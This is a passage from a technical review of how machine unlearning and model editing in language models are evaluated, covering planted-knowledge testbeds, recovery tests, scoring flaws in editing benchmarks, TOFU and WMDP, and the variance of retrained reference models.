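An edit that may change only the other 10% leaves the planted vectors exactly as training on the forget set left them, so it cannot recreate the model from step 1. The trade-off curves do not show this limit. An edit to the planted vectors could in principle recreate that model by returning them to their earlier values, although nothing in ordinary unlearning methods directs the edit toward those values.

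Lee and colleagues partly addressed this by training the edits to match the step-1 model's outputs at every feed-forward layer, a much closer target than the final answers. Edits to the other region matched these outputs about as well as edits to the planted one. This is good evidence that different weights can produce similar internal behaviour on the experiment's data.

It is weaker evidence about recovery, because matched outputs did not prevent fast relearning in the distillation experiments. An edit that cancels the effect of intact planted vectors might fail the same way if later training undid the cancellation. Lee and colleagues did not run a recovery test, so their experiment can't distinguish erasure from suppression.

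### LACUNA and its location score

LACUNA, a July 2026 testbed by Boglioni and colleagues, includes a recovery test. They planted the details of 1,200 invented people in two OLMo models, with 1 billion and 7 billion weights. They divided the people into six groups and gave each group its own random 5% of the eligible weights, which excluded a few parts of the model such as the last two layers. During training, text about a person could change only the weights of that person's group, while ordinary text could change any weight. Three groups supplied the forget set and three the retain set, so the knowledge to remove was in 15% of the eligible weights. Neither model memorised the details reliably when each group had only 1% or 2%.

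To score an edit's location, they compare how much it changed the planted weights with how much it changed the rest. Let $s_i$ measure the change to a randomly chosen planted weight and $s_j$ the change to a randomly chosen weight outside the planted set. The score is

$$\text{location score} = P(s_i > s_j) + \tfrac{1}{2}P(s_i = s_j).$$

Suppose two planted weights change by 0.9 and 0.4, and three others change by 0.5, 0.1 and 0. Pairing each planted weight with each of the others gives six pairs. The planted weight changed more in five of them, so the score is 5/6, or 0.83. An edit that ignored location would score about 0.5. Boglioni and colleagues tried several measures of change, including whether a weight moved back towards its value before planting, and reported whichever gave each method its highest score.

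They tested AlphaEdit, a successor to ROME; MemFlex, which uses gradients to choose parts of the model to edit; and SimNPO, a simplified form of negative preference optimisation. They also built OracleGrad, which receives the true location and may change only those weights. The results for email addresses in the smaller model were:

| Method | Forget-set answers still correct | Retain-set answers still correct | Location score |
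|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | 63.2% | 58.8% | 0.500 |
| MemFlex | 36.8% | 98.0% | 0.500 |
| SimNPO | 17.7% | 100% | 0.515 |
| OracleGrad | 1.6% | 100% | 0.915 |

The percentages count correct word pieces, so they include partly correct answers. SimNPO removed most of the forget-set answers and kept the retain set, although its location score was barely above chance. Ranking by location score would have put it almost level with AlphaEdit, which did far worse on both sets. For phone numbers, SimNPO even left fewer correct word pieces than OracleGrad (1.7% against 6.3%).

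OracleGrad scored 0.915 because it could change only the planted weights. Random noise added to the same weights would also score well, whether or not it removed any email addresses.

The score can also be low for an edit in exactly the right place. An edit that changes one in ten of the planted weights and nothing else scores 0.1 + 0.9/2 = 0.55, because a randomly chosen planted weight has a 10% chance of having changed and otherwise the pair is a tie. If those changes were enough to erase the knowledge, the edit would need fewer changes than OracleGrad but score much worse. OracleGrad itself probably scores below 1 because it, too, left some planted weights unchanged.

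Distance from the reference is therefore a poor guide to quality on this score, as premise 3 requires. But SimNPO's results do not make it a good edit overall. In the larger model, it lowered scores on MMLU, a broad exam for language models, by 25 to 31 percentage points, while OracleGrad lowered them by at most 1.5. The recovery test also suggested that OracleGrad's edits might be better.

### Recovery after the right edit

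For the recovery test, Boglioni and colleagues trained the edited models further on details of other invented people. The models had memorised these details, but they were in neither the forget set nor the retain set. The researchers then asked the models for each of the 100 forget-set answers 200 times and counted how many people's details came out at least once.

For email addresses, AlphaEdit and MemFlex leaked large parts of the forget set, SimNPO leaked less, and OracleGrad leaked least. This supports the idea that editing the planted weights erases more of the knowledge, but only for some kinds of data, because SimNPO and OracleGrad were equally resistant for phone numbers and driver's licence numbers. For licence numbers, both leaked the same people's details, which suggests that some answers are hard to remove whichever weights an edit changes.

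There were also exceptions in the other direction. The larger model leaked no phone numbers after unlearning with MemFlex, even though MemFlex had a location score of 0.500. The larger model generally leaked much less than the smaller one, and Boglioni and colleagues could not tell whether it had forgotten more or their test was too weak to draw out what it still knew.

### Why the two experiments disagree

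One experiment found no benefit from editing the planted weights, and the other found a sizeable benefit for some data. They differ in several ways that could explain this:

| | Lee and colleagues | Boglioni and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Planted material | Questions about invented authors | Personal details of invented people |
| Share of weights used for the forget set | 10% of value vectors | 15% of eligible weights |
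| Weights free for the retain set | All | Separate groups for the retained people |
| Main comparison | Same method, two locations | Different methods, one with the location |
| Recovery test | No | Yes |

The first possible explanation is that the studies measured different outcomes. Both results could be right if editing any of several regions changes answers equally well, but editing the planted region better prevents the original answers from returning. Location would then matter only when suppressing the original answers is not enough.

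OracleGrad may have done better simply because it used a better objective. It combined gradient ascent on the forget set with ordinary training on the retain set, while SimNPO used a different formula and different settings. OracleGrad could also change only 15% of the weights, which might have limited the damage regardless of where those weights were. Boglioni and colleagues report no run in which the same objective changed a random 15%, so their results do not show how much of OracleGrad's advantage came from knowing the location.

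How the knowledge was stored may also have mattered. LACUNA stored information about the forget-set and retain-set people in different weights, so an edit confined to the forget-set weights could not directly alter the retain-set weights. Lee and colleagues let the retain set change every weight before they planted the forget set, so their planted vectors also held some retained knowledge that an edit could damage. Knowing the location should help more when nothing else valuable is stored there.

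A better experiment would apply the same objective to three sets of weights in LACUNA's models: the planted weights, a random set of the same size, and all the weights. It would compare the edits at equal levels of forgetting and damage, then give each the same recovery test. Lee and colleagues ran the first half of this comparison and Boglioni and colleagues ran the second, but on different models with different data. Both also planted knowledge in randomly chosen weights, which ordinary training does not do, so even a clear result would need to be checked on knowledge that was not planted.

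### Location in ordinary models

Guo, Syed and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Unlearning*, came closer to that experiment, using knowledge that nobody had planted. In three open models with 7 to 9 billion weights, they changed facts about which sport an athlete plays. They kept the training procedure the same and varied only which parts of the model it could change.

Guo and colleagues preferred to change the feed-forward layers where a model seems to look up the fact. To find these layers, they trained probes to predict an athlete's sport from the activations after each layer. In Gemma 7B, one of the models, accuracy rose sharply between layers 2 and 7, so they took these as the lookup layers. Causal tracing often picked out other components, many of which help turn a fact into an answer after the model has looked it up. They expected that changing those components would hide the fact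 in one format but leave it available in others.

The results for unlearning all the basketball players fit this expectation:

| Parts of the model changed | Accuracy on the original question | Accuracy on multiple-choice questions |
|---|---|---|
| Lookup layers | 0.2% | 11.0% |
| Causal tracing | 20.1% | 84.9% |
| Random components | 95.2% | 82.2% |
| All feed-forward layers | 0% | 27.9% |
| The whole model | 0% | 19.6% |

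Editing the lookup layers gave the best result on multiple-choice questions and did no worse on MMLU than the other choices. Editing the whole model came second, well ahead of causal tracing, so choosing a location by causal tracing can be worse than not choosing one at all. Editing random components failed even on the original question, unlike the random vectors in Lee and colleagues' experiment. This may be partly because Guo and colleagues tuned the training settings for three of the locations and reused them for the others.

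Guo and colleagues also ran a recovery test after giving 16 or 64 athletes a wrong sport. They trained each edited model on the true sports of half the athletes and tested it on the other half. This restored as much as 63% of the lost accuracy after edits guided by causal tracing, compared with about 20% after edits to the lookup layers. Probes detected the true sport in the early layers almost perfectly after the causal-tracing edits, so those edits had probably suppressed the facts. The probe test slightly favors the lookup layers because Guo and colleagues used probes to choose them, but the recovery test doesn't have this bias.

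The gap between 63% and 20% does not show that an edit must change the lookup layers to resist recovery. In the full results, edits to random components, random feed-forward layers, all feed-forward layers and the whole model were all competitive on the recovery test with edits to the lookup layers. With a different set of facts, no location recovered more than 7%, so the test could hardly distinguish between locations. A score that rewarded only changes to the lookup layers would penalise some edits that resist recovery nearly as well as edits to those layers.

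### Knowledge that shares weights

The answer may depend less on whether an edit finds the right weights than on whether the model already stores its knowledge in separate places. *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt, September 2026) tested this with six small language models of 254 million weights each. All six learned from English Wikipedia, and the unlearning target was biology, about 3.7% of the text.

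The six models differed in how much of their training restricted biology articles to changing a small set of weights in each layer: none, the last 20%, 40%, 60% or 80%, or all of it. During that period, training also switched those weights off for a random tenth of the other articles, so the model learned to work without them. The longer this lasted, the more distinct the activations for biology and other subjects became, with the largest change between 40% and 60%.

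Wybitul and colleagues then applied three unlearning methods, none of which used the location of the biology knowledge, with five runs for each setting. They compared the damage to other subjects once the loss on biology had risen by 0.4 nats, which makes each word piece about two-thirds as likely on average. For two of the methods, the loss on other subjects rose about a quarter as much in the most separated models as in the untreated one. For the third, it rose about three-quarters as much, and the uncertainty ranges overlapped.

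Wybitul and colleagues acknowledge that the treatment may have changed more than the separation of subjects, and they didn't test whether the biology knowledge came back after further training. Still, the result supports the idea that storage explains why the two planted experiments disagree. Separate storage reduced the damage even for methods that weren't given a location to target, so some of OracleGrad's low damage may be due to how LACUNA's models learned.

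Boglioni and colleagues recommend that developers who train on sensitive data consider confining it to particular weights from the start. Those weights could then serve as a reasonable reference, because the developers would know where they had put the data and could check an edit without relying on another localisation method. Most existing models have no record of where such data is stored, so their edits can't be checked this way.

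## Which answer the changed model should give

Developers seldom know where an ordinary model stores a fact, so most researchers judge an edit by the model's answers. Their reference is then a string that the model should now produce or, in unlearning, stop producing. Anyone can check an output without looking inside the model, but someone has to decide which outputs to accept.

### The usual scores for an edited fact

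Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Mirage of Model Editing*, turned ordinary question-answering data into 19,249 edits. One of them concerns the photographer Grete Stern and comes with three questions:

| Score | Question | Expected answer |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability | To whom was Grete Stern married? | Horacio Coppola |
| Generalisation | Who was the spouse of Grete Stern? | Horacio Coppola |
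| Locality | When was the clock tower built in London? | 1859 |

The Space Needle edit had to meet the same three requirements. Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023) call them efficacy, paraphrasing and specificity in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*.

Scoring against a single target string can mark a right answer wrong. Suppose a question asks for the names of Barack Obama's children and the target is "Malia Obama and Sasha Obama". A common score, the match ratio, compares the output with the target position by position. If each word takes one position, the right answer "Sasha and Malia Obama" matches in none of the five positions, while the wrong answer "Malia Obama and Susan Obama" matches in four. Cohen and colleagues use a looser rule and accept any output of up to 20 word pieces that contains the target or another name for it. If the target were "Horacio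 Coppola", that rule would also accept "Horacio Coppola was her brother".

### Where the near-perfect scores came from

Yang and colleagues report that six editing methods on Llama 2 had an average reliability of about 96% under the usual scoring, but 38.5% when the model answered as it would for a user. In the latter test, ROME, MEMIT and a form of fine-tuning scored between 55% and 61%, while GRACE scored 1.2%.

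To find the causes, they varied the test conditions on Llama 3 with 3,000 of the questions. In the table, each row keeps the changes from the rows above and adds one more:

| Test conditions | Fine-tuning | ROME | MEMIT | WISE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual scoring | 100% | 98.5% | 96.5% | 90.8% |
| An instruction comes before the question | 93.7% | 93.0% | 90.7% | 83.8% |
| The model continues from its own words | 80.0% | 85.1% | 78.6% | 59.2% |
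| An AI judge replaces the match ratio | 75.1% | 78.3% | 70.4% | 48.2% |
| The output runs until the model stops | 52.8% | 55.6% | 52.9% | 10.8% |

The third row removes teacher forcing, in which the test supplies the correct beginning of the answer before asking for each next piece. If the model starts with "Horst", the test replaces this with "Horacio", and the model may well go on to "Coppola". The last row removes truncation, in which the usual test cuts the output to the length of the target and so hides any later mistakes. One edited model wrote that "April 1st ends at noon on April 2nd", and truncation would have left only the expected "April 1st".

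Most of the fall therefore comes from lenient testing, which gave the model part of the answer and its exact length, information no user could supply. Strict matching did not lower the old scores overall. Every score dropped further when the judge, which accepts other wordings, replaced the match ratio, so credit for partly wrong answers had raised the old scores more than any rejected rewordings had lowered them.

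The last row is harder to interpret because the judge had to mark a right answer wrong if the model repeated it, and edited models often repeat themselves. Asked who won the first Nobel Prize in physics, one wrote "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen" over and over. Despite this defect, the user would still have learned the answer. Yang and colleagues do not report how many answers were rejected for repetition, so it is unclear how much of the last drop, which ranges from 17.5 to 37.4 percentage points, comes from rejecting answers that contained the new fact. The size of each drop also depends on the order of the changes. Without the instruction, letting the model decide when to stop lowered fine-tuning's score from 100% to 20.2%.

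Sometimes the expected answer is wrong. One question asks for the first woman nominated to the Rajya Sabha, the upper house of India's parliament, and expects the boxer Mary Kom, who joined in 2016. But India's president had nominated the dancer Rukmini Devi Arundale in 1952. A model that names Arundale is marked wrong, much as a good patch can fail a test that requires a particular function name.

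### What else should change

A new fact usually has consequences. If Lionel Messi moves from Paris Saint-Germain to Inter Miami, he also plays in another league and probably lives in another country. Cohen and colleagues call these consequences ripple effects and wrote tests for them. They counted only edits that had succeeded, and only questions that relied on facts the model knew before the edit. Average accuracy still ranged from 38% to 66%. After edits with ROME, GPT-J drew the right logical conclusions in 53.8% of tests about randomly chosen subjects but only 5.5% of those about popular ones.

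The models could give many of the expected answers. When the researchers left the weights unchanged and put the new fact in the prompt after the words "Imagine that", LLaMA scored 29 points higher on average than it did after editing with ROME.

But some of the expected answers are only one of several that fit the edit. One edit gives the musician Prince a new brother, Nicholas Carminowe, and one of the benchmark's rules is that siblings share a mother. The changed model could give Nicholas Prince's mother, give Prince Nicholas's mother, or treat the two as half-brothers who keep their own mothers. Cohen and colleagues sensibly expect Prince's mother to stay the same, but the edit doesn't require it.

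Hase, Hofweber and colleagues (2024), in *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing*, argue that this problem is common. Philosophers have worked for decades on belief revision, or how a rational person should adjust old beliefs to fit a new one, without agreeing on a general answer. If a model learns that Barack Obama and Justin Trudeau are compatriots, both could be American, both Canadian, or both something else. If the British prime minister no longer lives at 10 Downing Street, the edit doesn't specify the new address. Even the edited fact may have more than one correct answer. In a widely used benchmark, the expected answer for Tom Hanks's profession is "actor", while a Google search lists 13 professions for him.

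Often the right response to an edit is a probability. Suppose that 60% of the people who attend a certain architecture school become architects, compared with 10% of everyone else, and that new evidence makes it 95% likely that Arthur Green went there. Then

$$P(\text{architect}) = 0.95 \times 0.60 + 0.05 \times 0.10 = 0.575.$$

"Architect" is the best single answer, but a model that gives it with near certainty has drawn too strong a conclusion.

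Hase and colleagues built an artificial world in which they could calculate such probabilities exactly. They trained a small language model, with 83 million weights, on generated sentences about people and places, in which facts such as education and occupation had known links. They then edited facts and compared the model's answers with those of an ideal reasoner that had received the same evidence. The model gave the new answer to the edited question every time. When the edit should also have changed the most likely answer to a related question, the model gave the right answer only 1% of the time.

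The related answer follows from the evidence and the rules of that world, so neither wording nor an arbitrary target explains this failure. But the result comes from one editing method on one small model. The standard also depends on choices the researchers had to make, such as how much weight the new evidence carries and which facts influence which. Outside an artificial world, people who request an edit rarely specify these choices.

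### Four replies to one question

Editing at least specifies a new answer. Unlearning often specifies only the old one. TOFU, a popular benchmark about invented authors, asks for the one born in Astana, Kazakhstan, on 7 February 1952. The answer to forget is Nikolai Abilov. Thaker, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Unlearning Benchmarks are Weak Measures of Progress*, put this question to a model trained without the forget set, and it invented an answer about a writer of historical fiction. That makes a wrong answer the closest of these four replies to the retrained model's behaviour:

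| Reply | Omits the old answer | Counts as abstaining | Resembles the retrained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I can't help with that." | Yes | Yes | No |
| "I don't know." | Yes | Yes | No |
| "Adwoa Ampomah." | Yes | No | Closest |
| "Ransomware is a type of malware." | Yes | No | No |

A score that only checks for the old answer can't distinguish the four replies. *Scalable and Robust LLM Unlearning by Correcting Responses with Retrieved Exclusions* (2025) defines success roughly this way, as a very low probability of any response that reveals the target knowledge, with the model's general ability intact. Word-overlap scores do distinguish the replies, but for a bad reason. The original answer begins "The notable author born on this date is", so a reply that gives a wrong name in the same sentence shares eight words with it and is scored as less forgotten than the remark about ransomware.

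Some researchers prefer that the changed model decline to answer. *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) trains models on 100 ways to say "I don't know" and counts the resulting refusals as success. Thaker and colleagues point out that a fixed refusal does not match a retrained model's behavior, and they consider it an open question whether an invented answer is better.

For privacy, "I don't know" seems the best of the four answers, provided that the model also gives it for people who weren't in its training data. If the model makes up answers about those people but says "I don't know" about Abilov, that suggests somebody had him removed, and a refusal suggests it more strongly. A wrong answer does no harm when the author is invented, but it could attach someone else's criminal record to a real person's name.

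Hazardous knowledge is different because developers don't need to hide that they removed it. An open refusal is fine as long as users can't get around it. A wrong answer might mislead an attacker, but it could also mislead a biologist with a legitimate question. The unlearning method in *BLADE* (2026) sometimes produces strings that are not language, and the paper argues that for sensitive subjects an obviously empty reply can be better than a plausible false one. Such a reply is still a poor result for the user, and *BLADE* suggests converting it to "I don't know" afterwards.

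But a good reply does not show that the knowledge is gone. In *Decoupling Knowledge Forgetting and Refusal Learning in MLLM Unlearning*, Chen, Wen and colleagues (2026) studied models that answer questions about pictures of invented people. Their method teaches the model to admit ignorance and separately suppresses the old answer. Without the suppression, the model still scored 4.1 out of 5 for the quality of its refusals. But when it had to choose among four options and could not refuse, it chose the supposedly forgotten answer 50% of the time.

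### Why the target is 25%

Multiple-choice questions avoid disputes about wording. Each question in the WMDP benchmark for hazardous knowledge has four options, and the model's answer is whichever of the letters A to D it assigns the highest probability. A model that guesses should be right 25% of the time, and *Large Language Model Unlearning via Embedding-Corrupted Prompts* (2024) states that accuracy close to this level indicates successful unlearning. Li and colleagues came near it with CUT, which lowered the accuracy of Zephyr, an open model with 7 billion weights, from 65.5% to 29.3% on biology and from 42.9% to 24.9% on cybersecurity.

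Many papers nevertheless treat lower as better without limit. *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* (2025) gives the 25% chance level and also equates lower accuracy with more successful forgetting. *Hallucination-Guided Unlearning* (2026), published in November, reads lower scores the same way. But a model that scores 0% has to recognise the right option in order to avoid it every time. If it always ranks that option last, an attacker who picks the last-ranked option gets every question right. Even an attacker who knows only the model's top choice gains something. If the model's accuracy is $a$, ruling out its choice and guessing among the other three succeeds with probability

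$$\frac{1-a}{3},$$

which is 25% when $a$ is 25% and 33% when $a$ is 0.

A low score alone doesn't show whether a model has forgotten the answers or learned to avoid them, so Chen and colleagues checked where their edited model ranked the right answer. With refusals disallowed, it ranked the right answer first in only 15.8% of cases, which is below chance, second in 30%, third in 30% and last in 24.2%. An attacker who always picked the option in the best single rank would have been right 30% of the time, which could be luck in a test of that size.

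Luck matters less on a longer test. *Layered Unlearning for Adversarial Relearning* (2025) treats a score as compatible with guessing if it lies within three standard deviations of 25%, where one standard deviation is $\sqrt{0.25 \times 0.75 / n}$ for $n$ questions. The biology part of WMDP has 1,273 questions, according to *ICCU* (2026), so the range is about 21.4% to 28.6%. A score of 15% on that part would be strong evidence that the model was doing something other than guessing.

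A score above chance would not prove that the model still had the knowledge, because some ways of guessing score better than others. In *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models* (2024), the longest option is right in 42% of the biology questions. Someone who knows no biology can score 42% by always choosing the longest option, and a model that avoided it would score about 19%. When the researchers left out the question and showed only the options, a small Google model still chose the right one for some questions, whatever order the options were in.

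The questions also don't line up perfectly with the knowledge to remove. *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* (2026) reports that 20 of 128 sampled cybersecurity questions did not test dangerous knowledge. A model that guesses on the other 108 and keeps its original accuracy of 58% on these 20 would score

$$\frac{0.25 \times 108 + 0.58 \times 20}{128} \approx 30\%.$$

If it answered all 20 correctly, it would score 37%. So a perfectly targeted edit could look worse than one that also removed harmless knowledge. *SHRED* (2026) adds that many WMDP questions depend on knowledge from outside the texts the benchmark supplies for unlearning, so even removing everything the model learned from those texts might not bring the score down to 25%.

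Conversely, a model can score near 25% and still have the knowledge. *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* (2026) lowered Zephyr's cybersecurity score from 43.1% to 26.5% by redirecting activations while the model ran. This suppressed the knowledge without changing the weights, so anyone with the weights could switch the redirection off.

### Small changes that broke the benchmarks

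In 2024, researchers relied heavily on a few such tests. Thaker and colleagues found that 82% of 72 unlearning papers from that year used separate forget and retain questions. They then made small changes to popular benchmarks that were not meant to trick the models.

First, they joined two TOFU questions, one about an author to forget and one about an author to keep. The retrained model invented an answer to the first and answered the second correctly. A model trained to prefer refusals refused both. ECO, which uses a classifier to recognise forbidden questions and scrambles them before the model reads them, did not scramble the pair, and the model named Nikolai Abilov. The model still had this knowledge, but the original questions had not exposed it because each asked about only one author.

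The next change exposed damage to knowledge that the model should have kept. In ordinary exam questions, Thaker and colleagues replaced one wrong option with "SARS-CoV-2", a term common in the WMDP forget set. The right option was still there, and the original model generally did slightly better than before. After unlearning with RMU, accuracy fell by 28 percentage points across all subjects, so the term disrupted the model's answers even to questions unrelated to viruses.

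Unclear targets made it easy to fit a method to the test. Every TOFU question or answer names its author, so Thaker and colleagues wrote a filter that replaces the reply with an apology when it finds a name on the forget list. It blocked at least 99.7% of the forget-set answers and none of the others, but removed nothing from the model. A user could get past it by describing an author without naming him, if the reply didn't name him either.

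ECO's classifier for WMDP had a similar weakness, at least in the first version of the paper. The testing software put the subject's name on a line above every question. Many of the harmless subjects had "college" in their names, and the classifier had learned to look for that word. When Thaker and colleagues deleted the line, the classifier's accuracy fell from 100% to 37%, which is below chance.

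Deciding which knowledge to remove is hard, as WMDP's own baseline, RMU, shows. RMU reduced accuracy on a general virology exam from 52.4% to 25.9%. WMDP classifies that exam as knowledge to keep, so the drop counts as a failure, but a developer worried about engineered viruses might have wanted some of that knowledge removed. Thaker and colleagues recommend that benchmarks specify exactly which data to forget, hold back some questions in unseen formats, and state what an attacker can do.

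Newer evaluations follow parts of this advice. A 2026 study that compares edits with retraining holds back paraphrases of its questions. *Unlearners Can Lie* (2026) checks whether a model stays consistent under paraphrases and follow-up questions, and reports that existing methods produced invented facts, leaks and strings of repeated rare words. Chen and colleagues added prompts designed to get around refusals, and changed the order of the answer options to check that their model had not merely learned to avoid a particular letter.

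The result also depends on how a test scores the answers. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (2025) describes a recovery test in which further training restored the original accuracy when the score used the most probable letter, but not when it used the most probable answer text. The same model could pass or fail depending on the scoring method, which many papers barely mention.

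*Unlearning vs. Obfuscation* (2025) examines the probabilities of all the options, as well as the top choice, to catch methods that hide the old answer among false ones instead of removing it. Each question offers the true answer, one false answer that the method trained into the model, and other false answers that the method never used. The score is the entropy, $-\sum_c p_c \ln p_c$, where $p_c$ is the probability of option $c$. With four options, a model that has no preference scores $\ln 4$, or about 1.39. A model that splits its probability equally between the true answer and the trained false one scores only 0.69, and its probabilities show that it still favors the true answer over the unused false ones.

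## A model retrained without the data as the reference

An edited model can be compared with a model retrained in the same way as the original but without the forget set. The forget set cannot have influenced the retrained model's answers, so the edited model should answer as the retrained one does. With this comparison, evaluators don't have to choose the right reply in advance.

Retraining without a person's data suits privacy requests because the data has no effect on the new model. Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*, call this exact unlearning. Approximate unlearning tries to produce the model that retraining would have produced, so the retrained model is the natural standard for judging it. But unlike a developer's patch, which stays the same each time a benchmark uses it, the retrained model differs from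 run to run because training depends on random choices such as the order of the examples.

### TOFU's forget-quality test

One proposal for a 2023 unlearning competition dealt with this randomness by training and editing more than 500 copies of a model. In *TOFU*, Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) thought this would take too much compute for language models, so they designed a test that needs only one reference.

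They had GPT-4 invent 200 authors, each with 20 questions and answers. Existing models had never read about these people, so Maini and colleagues could teach all 200 to a trained model in a short extra run. The reference is another copy of the same trained model, taught only the authors it should keep. This costs far less than training a language model from the start. The forget set holds 2, 10 or 20 of the authors, and the test has five steps:

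1. Take a forget-set question, such as which genre Carmen Montenegro mostly writes in. Prepare a reworded right answer (historical fiction) and five wrong answers in the same form (romance, for instance).
2. Compute the probability that the edited model gives to each answer, adjusted for length. Divide the average for the wrong answers by the figure for the right one to get the truth ratio.
3. Do this for every forget-set question, with both the edited model and the reference.
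4. For each value $x$, find the share of each model's ratios that are at or below $x$. Let $D$ be the largest difference between the two shares.
5. Convert $D$ into a p-value with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, a standard way to compare two sets of numbers. This p-value is the forget quality.

If a model gives the right answer an adjusted probability of 0.8 and the wrong answers 0.2 on average, the truth ratio is 0.25. A model trained without any text about Montenegro might give all of them 0.4, for a ratio of 1. An edit passes if the distributions of the edited and retrained models' ratios do not differ significantly, which usually means a p-value above 0.05.

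A p-value depends on the number of questions as well as on the size of the mismatch. With $n$ questions, the formula that Maini and colleagues give works out as

$$p \approx 2e^{-nD^2}.$$

If $D$ is 0.2, the forget quality is about 0.40 for a forget set of 2 authors (40 questions), which passes easily. For 20 authors (400 questions), the same $D$ gives a forget quality of 0.0000002. A pass on the small set may therefore mean only that the test had too few questions to detect a difference.

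Maini and colleagues recognized that references vary. They chose the truth ratio over the plain probability of an answer partly because two references trained with different random seeds might give the same answer different probabilities. They also compared references trained on 90%, 95% and 99% of the data, using forget-set questions that none of them had trained on, and got p-values between 0.77 and 0.99. The test therefore tolerates at least some of the ordinary variation between references.

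Some bad edits also pass this test. A model that writes gibberish may give right and wrong answers equally low probabilities, so its truth ratios can resemble those of a model never trained on the data about the authors. Maini and colleagues therefore report forget quality alongside a separate score for the model's remaining usefulness.

The score also depends on the wording of the right answer. In *Reference-Specific Unlearning Metrics Can Hide the Truth*, Cho, Hwang and colleagues (2025) used gradient ascent to make a model forget 1% of the authors. Forget quality, on a logarithmic scale where 0 is best, rose from −20.73 to −5.03, still failing but apparently much improved. The edited model still answered, word for word, that one author's father was a florist and his mother a game developer. When Cho and colleagues scored the same model against the original answers instead of reworded ones,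 forget quality fell to −31.05.

### Three retrainings, three sets of guesses

Cho and colleagues also trained three references that differed only in their random seeds. One forget-set question asks for the profession of Hsiao Yun-Hwa's father, which was not in the training data of any of the three. The table gives the surprisal of three possible answers under each model, in nats, where each extra nat means an answer is about 2.7 times less likely. The last two columns are for models edited with NPO and with DPO, which favours refusals.

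| Answer | Retraining A | Retraining B | Retraining C | NPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A professional videographer | 1.2 | 2.8 | 6.4 | 25.1 | 14.4 |
| A respected dermatologist in Taipei | 1.9 | 0.9 | 1.7 | 29.9 | 20.6 |
| A dietitian | 3.4 | 7.2 | 10.6 | 25.9 | 16.1 |

Retraining A gives "a professional videographer" a probability of 30%, and retraining C gives it less than 0.2%. The table somewhat exaggerates how unusual A is, because Cho and colleagues picked the answers with the highest probability under A. Still, all three are valid results of retraining.

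Now suppose that an edited model's surprise at "a professional videographer" is 3.8 nats, midway between A and C, and that a benchmark fails any model more than 1.5 nats from its reference:

| Model | Surprise | Distance from A | Distance from B | Distance from C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining A | 1.2 | 0 | 1.6 | 5.2 |
| Retraining B | 2.8 | 1.6 | 0 | 3.6 |
| Retraining C | 6.4 | 5.2 | 3.6 | 0 |
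| Edited model | 3.8 | 2.6 | 1.0 | 2.6 |

The edit passes only if the benchmark happens to use B. Each of the three retrainings would fail against either of the others, although each was retrained without the data and so meets the standard exactly. Failing against A alone therefore doesn't make the edit bad, but lying between two retrainings on one answer doesn't make it good, since it may lie far outside them on the next.

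The real edits in the study were nowhere near this close. All five unlearning methods gave each of A's ten likeliest answers a surprise of more than 13 nats, so any of the three references would have rejected them. Cho and colleagues also measured the overall distance between two models, by drawing answers from each and comparing the probabilities that both give to them:

$$\text{distance} = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim R}\left[\ln \frac{p_R(x)}{p_U(x)}\right] + \mathbb{E}_{x \sim U}\left[\ln \frac{p_U(x)}{p_R(x)}\right].$$

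Here $R$ is the reference, $U$ is the edited model, and $x$ is an answer drawn from one of them. No method made this distance as small as the distance between separately retrained models.

The gap was even wider for image generators that had to forget the style of Monet, Picasso or Van Gogh. Two retrained generators were less than 2 apart. The original was 84 to 108 from a retrained one, and the edited generators were 149 to 342 away, so unlearning had moved every one of them farther from the retrained one. The retrained generators consistently produced the same wrong style when prompted for a Van Gogh, while generators edited with the two methods that best evaded a style detector produced pictures with hardly any style.

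A single reference is therefore enough to reject edits that are this far off. Its randomness matters for edits that come close, which are the ones researchers most need to rank. But more references would not fix every error. The DPO model's most likely reply about Hsiao's father was "My understanding doesn't cover that subject", which had a surprisal of 72 nats under a retrained model. If "I don't know" is the best reply about a private person, scoring against any retrained reference will wrongly penalize it.

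### Luck in the starting model

An edit also starts from one trained model, which itself depends on random choices. In *On the Importance of Multiple Training Seeds for Evaluating Machine Unlearning*, Lanyon, Finke and colleagues (2025) trained 75 versions of each image classifier and ran each unlearning method ten times on every version. Most researchers use a single version and repeat only the unlearning.

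After Lanyon and colleagues corrected a mistake in the code for SSD, one of the methods, it involved no randomness, so ten runs on one classifier gave identical results. But when SSD was used to forget a whole class, accuracy on that class had a standard deviation of about 21 percentage points across the 75 classifiers. Someone who tested SSD on only one classifier would have seen no variation and might have reported a score far from the average.

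With $I$ starting models and $J$ unlearning runs on each, the variance of the average score is

$$\frac{1}{I}\left(\sigma^2_{\text{train}} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{unlearn}}}{J}\right),$$

where $\sigma^2_{\text{train}}$ comes from the starting model and $\sigma^2_{\text{unlearn}}$ from the unlearning run. For UNSIR, another of the methods, the two variances averaged 38.6 and 22.9. Ten runs on one starting model leave a standard deviation of 6.4 percentage points, while one run on each of ten starting models leaves 2.5. More runs on the same model cannot bring the first figure below 6.2.

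Retrained classifiers usually varied less than edited ones, so this study is better evidence that the results of editing vary by chance than that references vary widely. Lanyon and colleagues also ran a small test on TOFU with five starting models. For some methods, including gradient ascent, forget quality and usefulness covered nearly the whole possible range. Each new 1-billion-weight starting model took about ten minutes to train, so training time is a poor reason to use only one in such a benchmark.

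### A pass mark that the reference failed

Yang and Yeung (2026), in *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration*, tested the retrained reference in the same way as the edits. They used nine small language models from five families, with up to 1.7 billion weights, and five random seeds for each, for a total of 45 cases. In each case they taught the model four made-up facts to forget and four to keep. They trained the reference in the same way, but without the facts to forget. They then made 820 edited models with five kinds of method, including gradient ascent and negative preference optimisation.

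To pass their original mark, a model had to meet three conditions:

- On new phrasings, the forgotten facts must not be significantly easier for the model than similar facts it has never learned.
- The loss on the facts to keep must be at most 0.5 nats.
- After relearning the forgotten facts, the model must be within 0.5 nats of the original model on other material.

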